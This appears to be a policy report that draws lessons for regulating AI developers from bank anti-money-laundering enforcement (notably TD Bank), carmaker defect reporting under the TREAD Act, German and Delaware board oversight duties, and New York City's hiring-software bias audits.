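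The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, administered by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The required parts of a bank's compliance programme come from a 1992 law, according to the preamble to a proposed rule (FinCEN, 2026). A bank must have internal controls (the policies, procedures and software that find suspicious activity), have its own auditors or an outside firm test them independently, name an officer to run the programme day to day, and train its staff. Congress made such programmes mandatory in 2001, and FinCEN later added a duty to understand who each customer is and what activity to expect from them.

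### From a software rule to a report

A large bank handles too many transactions for people to read, so software checks them against rules, which banks call scenarios. One scenario at TD Bank, the subject of the largest case so far, flagged personal accounts that received two or more transfers totaling at least $10,000 within five business days. If a customer whose account normally receives only a salary gets three transfers of $4,000 in one week, the software generates an alert and adds it to a queue.

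An analyst then looks at the account. If the money has an ordinary explanation, such as the sale of a car, the analyst closes the alert. If nothing explains the money, the analyst passes the case to an investigator, who examines the customer's other transactions and decides whether to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report. The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting facts that may justify a report. FinCEN passes reports on to law enforcement agencies. The bank may separately decide to close the account. Branch staff can also start this process, for example by referring a customer who refuses to show identification.

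A bank must report transactions worth $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve crime or have no apparent lawful purpose. A bank that fails to report them is therefore equally liable whether it was suspicious or should have been. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank explains that, in a civil case, the government can prove a wilful violation by showing reckless disregard or wilful blindness. Among the state AI laws, New York's "reasonable belief" standard is the closest to "reason to suspect".

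### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate monitoring programme, file inaccurate reports on cash and launder money. Four federal agencies imposed penalties totalling almost $3.8 billion, but they credited some payments against one another's penalties, so the bank paid about $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations*, 2024).

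According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted as part of its plea, from about 2011 the bank's software did not screen domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries wages and bill payments), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion went unscreened, which was 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

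Most of these payments were surely innocent, and a bank can reasonably give some kinds of payment less attention. But TD Bank never systematically reviewed its decision. In 2012, it raised its risk rating for domestic transfers to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed a monitoring scenario to cover them, but an executive rejected it. Another employee raised the problem in 2019 and 2020, again without success.

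The main reason was that senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. It admitted that it added no monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine.

The bank received repeated warnings. Regulators fined it $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity in a Ponzi scheme. That year, its main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told it to develop procedures for adding scenarios as risks changed. In 2018, internal auditors found that the software was using an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020, they found that the bank still had no procedure for adding scenarios, and that many reviews of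 existing ones had been outstanding since 2017. The 2021 audit found that the problems remained. The boards of directors had received the findings and the plans for fixing the problems.

FinCEN also found that the bank's internal auditors failed to test the bank's claims about which transactions its monitoring covered. When they tested its risk assessment process, they checked whether controls existed, which is part of a design test, but not whether anyone used them properly, which is the operating test.

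One customer, Da Ying Sze, moved about $470 million through the bank with a group of associates, often by depositing large amounts of cash in other people's accounts. Sze gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some staff sent referrals, but the overloaded team that received them told branches to stop sending them about certain customers, including Sze's group. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity.

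The law also sets out how to count violations, which California's AI law does not. FinCEN could charge a bank up to $69,733 for each day without an adequate programme, or up to about $255 million over ten years. Each missing, late or inaccurate report carries a further penalty, and the maximum for each is at least $69,733.

### The records that proved it

Much of the evidence came from documents that the bank's staff wrote for other purposes. In their annual self-assessments, the global head of the programme and the officer responsible for it in the United States listed staying within the flat budget as an accomplishment. In a 2019 email, the global head had also referred to the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance. These documents showed that managers knew the programme was short of money and that the bank encouraged them to accept this.

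In instant messages from 2021, the programme's lead technologist and a colleague discussed what "the bad guys" thought of the system, and the answer was "Easy target". Executives learned how large the gap was from at least four presentations between August 2023 and February 2024, which compared the system with the one the bank was preparing to replace it with. According to one, the new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month. The executives did not add temporary controls or tell regulators.

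Transaction records let investigators work out what a missing rule would have caught. In 2011, the bank switched off a scenario that flagged large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly for a short time. A group claiming to trade in jewellery and precious metals later deposited $122 million in cash in one account without triggering any alerts. The old scenario would have generated about 161. An AI regulator could run the same kind of test if developers kept their raw logs and every version of their detection rules.

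This case might lead companies to write less down, but in banking that is also risky. When a regulator found the gap in coverage, TD Bank said it had historically judged the transfers to be low risk, but it later could not find any analysis to support the claim. If a company has a duty to document such decisions, missing records become evidence against it, which partly offsets the incentive to avoid creating records.

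### What examiners can measure

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of activity that the monitoring software screens. A bank has to record every payment to keep its accounts, so an examiner knows the total. The examiner still has to trace payments into the software, because the bank's description of what it screens may be wrong. According to TD Bank's yearly assessments, its system covered clearing house transfers, but it covered only the small international portion. Nobody had tested which types of transaction the software received.

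Monitoring a large share of transactions does little good if the alert thresholds are wrong. In 2020, TD Bank added payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two scenarios designed for larger wire transfers. One was set to flag more than $10,000 arriving within five days, but the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 over 30 days, so Zelle payments alone could hardly ever trigger an alert. Yet in 2021 the bank's executives told the OCC that they were monitoring Zelle, and cited these scenarios.

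Banks can check an alert threshold by sampling transactions just below it. If many of them warrant a report, the threshold is too high. TD Bank's responsible officer explained this method to an internal committee after another bank got into trouble for abandoning it. But TD Bank had also largely stopped such tests, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. At an AI developer, an auditor could sample model actions that the monitoring software scored just below the alert threshold.

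Examiners also measure the backlog of alerts and the time to report. TD Bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018, and it filed over 6,000 suspicious activity reports late during its backlogs. The bank took even longer to act on its findings. For a time, one employee handled all requests to close personal accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers the bank had decided to drop moved more than $5 billion through accounts that were still waiting to be closed.

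A company can improve some of these figures by monitoring less carefully. The global head responded to the backlog partly by seeking ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". For high-risk countries, managers approved only changes to scenarios that would not increase the number of false alarms. Examiners therefore need to read the measures together, since a backlog could shrink because the bank has hired analysts or because it has switched off rules.

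### Reviews of past transactions and outside monitors

A review of past transactions, or lookback, can find suspicious activity that live monitoring missed. TD Bank must pay an independent consultant to re-examine activity from 2018 onwards, including payments that its old software did not cover. The final report is due by April 2027, and the bank must then file any missing suspicious activity reports. A lookback is slow and expensive, and it comes too late to stop the original crimes, but it lets the regulator estimate how much the bank missed without relying on the bank's own alerts.

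The FinCEN order also requires TD Bank to have an outside monitor for four years. The bank pays the monitor and proposes three candidates, but FinCEN chooses among them and can reject all three. Neither the monitor nor the monitor's firm may work for the bank for two years afterwards. Illinois lets AI developers choose their own auditors and has no similar ban on later work.

Outside monitors have limits, as an earlier case against the British bank HSBC showed. In December 2012, HSBC admitted serious failures in its monitoring of transactions, including wire transfers from Mexico, and agreed to pay about $1.9 billion. Prosecutors postponed criminal charges for five years on condition that the bank improve under an outside monitor. In 2015, they told the court that the monitor considered the bank's progress too slow, but they dropped the charges when the agreement expired in December 2017.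 A judge had ordered the release of one of the monitor's reports in redacted form, but an appeals court overturned the order, so the public had little means of judging whether HSBC had earned the dismissal.

### When penalties produce too many reports

Heavier penalties can also make a reporting system less useful. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled a bank that is fined for not reporting a transaction that the government prosecutes as money laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports transactions that it considers almost certainly harmless, and the government can no longer tell which reports matter.

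A simplified example with invented figures shows how this happens. Suppose that 1% of transactions are money laundering and that the bank's monitoring correctly classifies 90% of innocent transactions and 90% of criminal ones. Then about 8.3% of the transactions that look suspicious are laundering, compared with only about 0.11% of those that look innocent. Suppose also that each report costs the bank $100 and that the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering on its own.

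The bank reports a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds $100. For suspicious-looking transactions, the fine must be above $12,000 (0.083 × 0.1 × $12,000 is about $100). For innocent-looking ones, it must be above $892,000. Between those amounts, the bank reports only what looks suspicious. With a fine of $1 million, it reports everything, so the government learns nothing from the reports.

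Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would stop the bank from reporting innocent-looking transactions under the $1 million fine, but the bank would still report suspicious ones. In the model, fines should also fall as the harm from laundering rises, because the government would investigate more and the bank would already be more likely to be caught. That conclusion depends on the government being able to find laundering on its own, which is doubtful for dangers inside an AI developer.

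The evidence for this theory is mixed. In a 2006 draft, Takáts noted that American fines and reports had risen over the previous decade while money laundering prosecutions had fallen. But many other things changed in those years, including prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports because of the inspections, especially when the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

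American financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, by the Treasury's count. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, law enforcement contacted the bank about a median of 4% of its reports. That figure understates how often the reports are used, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. When GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But a report that an investigator consulted may have added little to the case.

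Penalties for poor systems are less likely to encourage over-reporting than penalties for individual missed reports, because a bank can't fix a gap in coverage or an untested threshold by reporting more harmless customers. Much of the case against TD Bank concerned such failures, although FinCEN also penalised it for failing to file reports. A state is also less likely to receive too many incident reports from AI developers, because only a handful of them are large. The problem is more likely to arise inside the developer, where monitoring software that flags too much can produce more alerts than staff can review.

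### The Treasury's reform

The US Treasury now wants banks and their examiners to spend less effort on minor faults. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a new programme rule, replacing a proposal from 2024. The rule would separate whether a bank has established a proper programme from whether it has implemented one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. This is close to the distinction between a design test and an operating test.

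Three other bank regulators issued a matching proposal at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. The law firm still described the rules as proposals in late October. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, the rule will take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, according to the consulting firm K2 Integrity (2026).

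TD Bank's failures would easily count as systemic, but systemic failures can look technical at first. An outdated list of countries might have seemed a minor fault in 2018, but it was an early sign that the bank had stopped maintaining its scenarios. An examiner who sets such faults aside needs another way to notice a systemic failure.

The Treasury is also considering higher reporting thresholds and more allowance for long-standing customers, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That would reduce the number of reports, but a long relationship with a bank is imperfect evidence of innocence. Sze's group sometimes used existing accounts with no history of suspicious activity.

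### What an AI regulator lacks

A bank's ledger provides a total for measuring how much activity is monitored, but an AI regulator has no ready-made equivalent. A developer could count staff sessions with a model, an AI agent's actions, or computing time, and each would give a different coverage figure. Models running outside the company's usual tools might not appear in any of these counts. The regulator could require developers to route all internal use through systems that log it, then compare those logs with records of computing use. This would give the regulator a total for activity but not for dangerous events, much as banks don't know how much laundering they miss.

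The OCC also assigns examiners permanently to the largest banks, while outside assessors work at AI companies by agreement, without a comparable legal power. Permanent examiners are not enough by themselves, because a bank can report progress it never delivers. TD Bank told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing better monitoring scenarios for high-risk customers, but it never introduced them. An examiner has to test the working software as well as attend meetings.

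Banking regulators can also draw on decades of cases. FinCEN had published warnings about the use of foreign cash machines for laundering in 2010 and 2014, so TD Bank could hardly claim that the method was new when its analysts found it in 2019. AI developers have far fewer public examples of what their monitoring should catch. Bank examiners also benefit from criminal investigations that begin elsewhere. TD Bank discovered that several employees were helping launderers only after police arrested one of them in 2023. If a model misbehaves only inside the company that developed it, there may be no outside victim or police investigation to reveal that the monitoring missed it.

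## Enforcement cases on early warning: carmakers and company boards

Most industries have no record like a bank's ledger against which to check monitoring, so lawmakers have to decide what a company must show outsiders about its search for problems. The US TREAD Act of 2000 requires carmakers to send the government specified figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims every quarter. Company law in Germany and in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to have a system that warns them of trouble, but lets them decide what it contains.

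### What carmakers must send

After a series of deaths involving Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to collect data that might reveal defects early. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress, describes the resulting rules. Every quarter, a company that makes at least 5,000 cars or light trucks a year must report its production and every claim or notice it has received alleging that a vehicle caused a death or injury. It must also report the number of property damage claims, customer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (notes from staff or dealers about something that failed) for each part of the vehicle involved. It sends NHTSA copies of some field reports, but not those written by dealers.

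A separate rule requires a carmaker to notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. Like the incident reports in the AI laws, this notice depends on what the company has concluded, but the quarterly data do not. For example, the carmaker must count a complaint about a stalling engine even if its engineers think the driver was at fault.

### Honda and Fiat Chrysler

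In late 2014, Honda disclosed that it had failed to report 1,729 deaths and injuries between July 2003 and June 2014 (Nawaguna, 2015, *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car*). Eight of the cases involved ruptured Takata air bags, which were already under huge recalls.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Honda lists mundane causes for the omissions. Honda had not properly recorded in one of its databases when some claims arrived, so its system never passed those claims on. Coding errors caused other claims to be left out, and Honda had interpreted "notice" too narrowly. But the company had known about the omissions since 2011 and waited three years to act, according to Claims Journal's *Feds End Honda Probe for Failing to Report Deaths, Injuries* (2016).

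Honda agreed to pay $70 million, half for failing to report deaths and injuries and half for failing to report warranty claims and other data. Each half was the most that Congress then allowed for a related series of violations, and the Department of Transportation was asking to have that limit raised to $300 million. The fine for one violation was up to $7,000 a day. If each of the 1,729 missing death and injury reports had counted as a separate violation, the total could have reached the $35 million limit on the third day, and Honda would have owed nothing more for the remaining eleven years. A state that writes a rule for counting violations of its AI law therefore also has to check that a cap on the total fine doesn't make the rule ineffective.

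Fiat Chrysler admitted similar failures in December 2015. Its reporting software did not recognise some claims and had never been updated for the company's new brands, according to NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015). The gaps went back to 2003, when reporting began. The Los Angeles Times' *Fiat Chrysler to pay $70 million fine to U.S. government* (2015) reported that the company also paid $70 million, on top of a $105 million penalty that year for mishandling 23 recalls. Fiat Chrysler was the fifth carmaker NHTSA had penalised in 14 months, according to AutoInformed's *US DOT Fines Fiat Chrysler $70 Million more*.

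Neither case depended on anyone's intentions. NHTSA only had to show that Honda had received a claim and not reported it, not that Honda meant to hide the claims or that reporting them would have saved a life. Even though a software fault explained the failure, it was not a defence, so companies have a good reason to test their reporting software.

Discovering that anything was missing was harder. Two NHTSA employees had phoned Honda in late 2011 or early 2012 about inconsistencies in its figures, but they never got a full explanation, and the agency did nothing more until Honda came forward. Fiat Chrysler found the extent of its reporting gaps while looking into a discrepancy in its data. An outsider can easily prove that a particular claim is missing from a company's reports, but only after learning of the claim from another source. NHTSA seems to have recognised this, since its order made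 Honda pay for two outside audits of its reporting and publish both, without withholding any part as privileged or confidential.

### General Motors and the data nobody connected

General Motors (GM) sent NHTSA a great deal of data about its most notorious defect, but NHTSA still missed it. The ignition switch in several GM models could slip out of the "run" position when a driver's knee knocked the key. The engine then cut out, the power steering and power brakes stopped working, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

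The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015) found that between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled. Some described the fault exactly. In March 2005, a GM employee wrote that a Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder. GM filed that report under engine cooling, a similar one from 2007 under electrical faults, and a bulletin to dealers about the same problem under steering. Anyone counting reports by category would therefore have underestimated the problem.

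A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about the car's ignition switching off. In a February 2007 report, the trooper concluded that the key had probably turned and stopped the air bags from deploying. GM told NHTSA that the crash involved none of the listed parts, but the supporting documents included the trooper's report. Two NHTSA employees reviewed those documents that year, and neither noted the trooper's explanation. In November 2007, the agency considered a wider investigation of the air bags but decided against it without recording why. The employee assigned to keep watching the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

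GM's first fine was for missing the five-day deadline, not for its quarterly data. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), it paid $35 million, again the maximum. In September 2015, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and agreed to forfeit $900 million in return for deferred prosecution. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors And Deferred Prosecution*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable air bags. They kept their investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, and GM told NHTSA about 20 months later.

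GM paid most for hiding what it had learned. If its investigators had never connected the switch to the air bags, prosecutors would have had a far weaker case, although the cars would have been just as dangerous. Requiring a company to report a fixed set of data partly corrects this, because it must report even the complaints it has not understood, but someone else then has to work out what they mean.

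### A regulator that did not use what it had

The 2015 audit explains why NHTSA so often failed to do so. NHTSA's director of defect investigations told the auditors that the agency relied on an "honor system" for early-warning data. It had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it to check that data. It requested the documents behind the figures an average of 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009, but only four times a year from 2010 to 2014. In 2004 it discovered that a maker of recreational vehicles was not reporting deaths and injuries, but it did not open an investigation until 2014.

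The categories were weak. Carmakers had to sort the problems of a vehicle with perhaps 15,000 components into 24 codes, and NHTSA declined to advise them on how to do it. Staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire".

NHTSA's statistical analysis was also poor. The agency ran several tests on the counts but had not worked out what results to expect if no vehicle had a defect, so it couldn't tell a real cluster from chance. Some of the people interpreting the results had no training in statistics. One employee spent roughly half of each working day doing the first review of all consumer complaints, about 330 a day, and set aside about 90% of them.

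Later audits found only partial progress. In February 2016, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that NHTSA had written a training plan in response to a 2011 audit but had not carried it out. The agency then reorganised its defects office and increased its staff from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Yet it opened about as many investigations as before, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023). Of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019, 26 missed their deadlines. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days. A smaller sample from 2021 averaged 296 days, still more than twice the target. The defects office had also left 41% of its records on possible defects without the score meant to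 decide which to pursue first.

The office does more than the number of investigations suggests, because carmakers often recall vehicles after informal discussions with it. It oversaw 966 recalls in 2019, but this figure doesn't show that the quarterly counts helped. NHTSA's own 2023 study concluded that copies of individual reports were among the most useful data, and that counts of complaints and field reports were the least useful, although they cost companies a lot to produce.

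The same study identified a more important gap. Carmakers do not have to tell NHTSA which possible safety defects they are evaluating internally. The agency proposed that some of them send it a list of these evaluations every two months. Under that rule, GM should have listed its air bag investigation in 2012, and leaving it out would itself have been a clear violation. An AI regulator could ask developers for a similar list of every open investigation into a model's dangerous behaviour, with the date it began and the person responsible. California's periodic summaries of risk from internal use come closest, but the developer largely decides what they contain.

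### Germany's early-warning duty

Germany chose a general duty in 1998, after several corporate collapses and near-collapses. A German stock corporation has a managing board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managing board. Section 91(2) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the managing board to take suitable measures, in particular to set up a monitoring system, to detect early any development that threatens the company's survival. The section does not specify data, tests or thresholds.

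At listed companies, the auditor of the annual accounts must also judge whether the managing board has taken these measures and whether the monitoring system can perform its function. Under PS 340, a standard from the Institute of Public Auditors in Germany (IDW), the auditor establishes what measures exist, assesses whether they would catch the important risks in time, and samples records to see whether staff followed them during the year. The auditor therefore tests the design of the measures and then their operation, which is more than Illinois clearly requires of an AI auditor. The auditor does not judge whether the board then made the right decision about a risk.

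The IDW revised the standard for financial years beginning in 2021. A company is now expected to work out how much loss it could survive and to consider its risks in combination. For example, a company with €100 million of capital can survive either of two €60 million losses but not both. AI developers face a similar problem if they separately test a model's hacking skill and its ability to evade monitoring, because a model that is moderately good at both may be more dangerous than either result suggests.

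Shareholders of German companies vote every year on whether to approve the board's conduct. In April 2007, a regional court in Munich annulled one such vote because the managing board had not documented its early-warning system, which the court treated as a serious breach of the law. Under this reasoning, an outsider can establish a breach by showing that the documents are missing, without having to prove that the system failed. The penalty was slight, however, because a vote of approval in Germany does not waive the company's claims against its managers, so losing it is mainly an embarrassment.

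German courts can also make managers pay damages. In 2013, the Munich court ordered a former finance chief of Siemens, Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, to pay the company €15 million for failing to ensure that it had an effective anti-bribery system, despite repeated signs that the existing one did not work. He later settled for much less. The reasoning would fit an AI developer whose managers are repeatedly told that nobody reads the alerts, although the case was more about the duty to obey the law than about detecting threats to a company's survival early.

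After more than 25 years of these audits, there is very little public evidence about whether they work. Auditors give their conclusions in a detailed report to the supervisory board, and companies do not normally publish that report. Researchers therefore can't compare the conclusions with later failures, as Rice and Weber did with American reports on financial controls.

The best-known failure is Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's leading share index that collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. As a listed company, it had to have its early-warning system checked, and its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Markus Braun, with fraud, which he denied. If they are right, better detection inside the company would have helped little, because the warnings would have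 gone to the managing board he led. An AI developer has a milder version of this problem when its alerts go only to executives who want to release the model.

The German parliament responded in 2021 with a law that made companies change auditors after ten years and gave the financial regulator, BaFin, stronger powers to investigate accounts. The law also added section 91(3), which requires listed companies to have internal control and risk management systems that are appropriate and effective for their business and its risks. The requirement that these systems be effective is stricter than anything in section 91(2), but parliament did not extend the auditor's statutory check to the new subsection.

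### Delaware's duty and why claims usually fail

In Delaware, judges created a similar duty for company directors. Caremark International, a health care company, had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that included illegally paying doctors to refer patients. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the alleged misconduct. In a 1996 decision approving a settlement of the suit, the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable information and reporting system. Lawyers call suits alleging a breach of this duty Caremark claims.

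Directors can breach this duty by setting up no reporting system, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it. Either way, a stockholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, partly because many companies' charters exempt directors from paying damages for it. In 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court applied this test to AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a compliance programme and they had no warning that it was failing.

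Procedure makes these claims harder still. The claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder who wants to sue anyway must persuade the judge that most of the directors could not decide fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The stockholder must do so with specific facts at the start of the case, before getting the right to question witnesses or demand emails.

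GM's stockholders sued its directors after the ignition switch recalls and lost in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2015). An internal investigation had found that no single board committee was responsible for vehicle safety and that the directors had not heard about the switch until February 2014. The stockholders argued that a proper system would have alerted the directors years earlier. The judge replied, in effect, that the stockholders were complaining about a poor system, not the absence of one. The board had created a risk committee and appointed a chief risk officer in 2010. Its papers included presentations on quality and a list of the company's top 25 risks, one of which was a large product recall.

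The evidence that GM had a functioning system included the database it kept to comply with the TREAD Act. The stockholders pointed out that the database had no category for ignition switches and so could not reveal a trend. The judge counted it anyway, because the stockholders had not alleged that the directors knew about this flaw. A database built to satisfy one legal duty therefore helped the directors defeat a claim under another, even though it had not helped anyone find the defect. Edelman and colleagues observed something similar in discrimination cases, but here the judge was applying a test that depended only on what the directors knew, not on how well the system worked.

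The directors' ignorance also protected them, because plaintiffs who claim that directors failed to watch over an existing system must show that they saw "red flags" and ignored them. GM's lawyers and engineers had reported none to the board. A company that escalates bad news poorly therefore gives its directors a better defence than one that escalates it well. Arlen's argument about monitoring and corporate fines applies to boards too. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016), a brief order that adopted the lower court's reasons.

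### When the minutes are empty

Three years later, the same court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. Three people had died in 2015 after its products spread listeria, a dangerous bacterium. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) describes years of warnings to managers. Inspectors had found water dripping into ice cream cartons and equipment left on the floor. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

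According to the complaint, none of this reached the board. The board's minutes recorded no discussion of listeria until after the first recall in February 2015. Sanitation came up once in 2014, when a manager said that an outside audit had gone well. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule about what managers had to report. Given that the company made only ice cream, the judges thought it reasonable to infer that the directors had made no effort at all to oversee food safety.

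Blue Bell had sanitation procedures, ran tests and hired an outside auditor. But these informed managers, and the court wanted something that informed the board. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a note by the law firm Jones Day, interprets the case as requiring directors to monitor "mission critical" subjects, but stresses how unusual the facts were.

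The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders had obtained board records, which showed no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular discussion of it. Managers reported to the board only occasionally, and mostly about business. The judge allowed claims that the directors had set up no system for monitoring safety and that they had ignored the red flag of the first crash by treating it largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

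Stockholders had similar sources of evidence in the GM, Blue Bell and Boeing cases. Delaware lets them inspect certain company records if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. If they ask for everything the board saw about safety and the company produces nothing, the judge can infer that the board saw nothing. Minutes that don't mention safety therefore count against directors, much as missing records can count against a bank. Minutes and board papers matter even more since Delaware amended its law in March 2025, because stockholders can now usually get only formal records like these.

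Board minutes are less reliable for telling whether a monitoring system is useful. Directors at both GM and Blue Bell were unaware that their company's product was killing people. GM's board had a committee and a list of risks, and the judge dismissed the case against its directors. A cautious board can get much of the same protection by putting safety on the agenda every quarter, whatever it does with the information. Some boards will ask better questions once they have to hold the meeting, but the law does not test whether they do.

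None of these suits ended in a judgment that the directors had broken their duty. Blue Bell's case also settled, for $60 million. The suits show what a stockholder has to allege to get past the first stage, and that doing so can lead to a large settlement.

### Could it work against an AI developer?

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a Caremark claim about how an AI developer checks for dangerous models. A stockholder could argue that safety is as central to such a company as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell, particularly now that state laws require large developers to manage catastrophic risk. The claim would probably depend on whether the board had a committee for model safety, how often it met, and whether test results and serious alerts reached it.

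Most developers could probably defeat the claim that they had no system at all. California's law already requires them to give directors quarterly reports from the internal whistleblower channel, and the White House accord includes a promise of a board committee. But those reports could also provide the red flags that GM's stockholders lacked. In 2023, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas, so a head of safety who kept serious warnings from the board could be a defendant too.

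The claim is still a poor substitute for public enforcement. Only stockholders can bring it, and any money goes to the company for its own losses, not to people a model has harmed. In practice, stockholders sue after a disaster has cost the company a great deal. The claim also depends on where the company is incorporated. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and other developers could do the same. Germany's section 91(2) has a similar gap because it protects the company's survival, and a model could seriously harm the public without bankrupting a rich developer.

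When a rule requires a company to report specified data, a regulator can prove that the company withheld a record without proving what anyone knew. Under a general duty, stockholders who can see the board's minutes can prove that directors never asked about a danger. Neither approach, on its own, shows that the company looked properly for risks. A regulator could come closer to showing this by requiring an AI developer to send the same list of open safety investigations to the agency and to its board on the same day. If the list omitted an investigation, the developer would have broken a reporting rule. If the list included it but the board's minutes did not mention it for a year, the directors would have to explain why.

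## Mandatory audits of hiring software and online platforms

Two laws already make companies hire outsiders to audit algorithms, and Illinois will impose a similar requirement on AI developers from 2028. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports appeared in late 2024.

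### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or selects people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is one system, one applicant or one job posting. California's AI law also doesn't specify what counts as one violation.

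The audit is mostly arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's selection rate (40%) by the men's (50%) gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But a rejected applicant could cite that figure in a discrimination suit, and the city offers no safe harbour to employers that publish bad results.

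Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that says its software's score is one of several equally weighted factors doesn't need an audit, even if another employer using the same software does.

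### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the rules, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted no audit broke the law without knowing whether the law covers that employer. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Compliance was therefore 100% if only those 14 used software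 that the law covers, and 5% if all 267 did.

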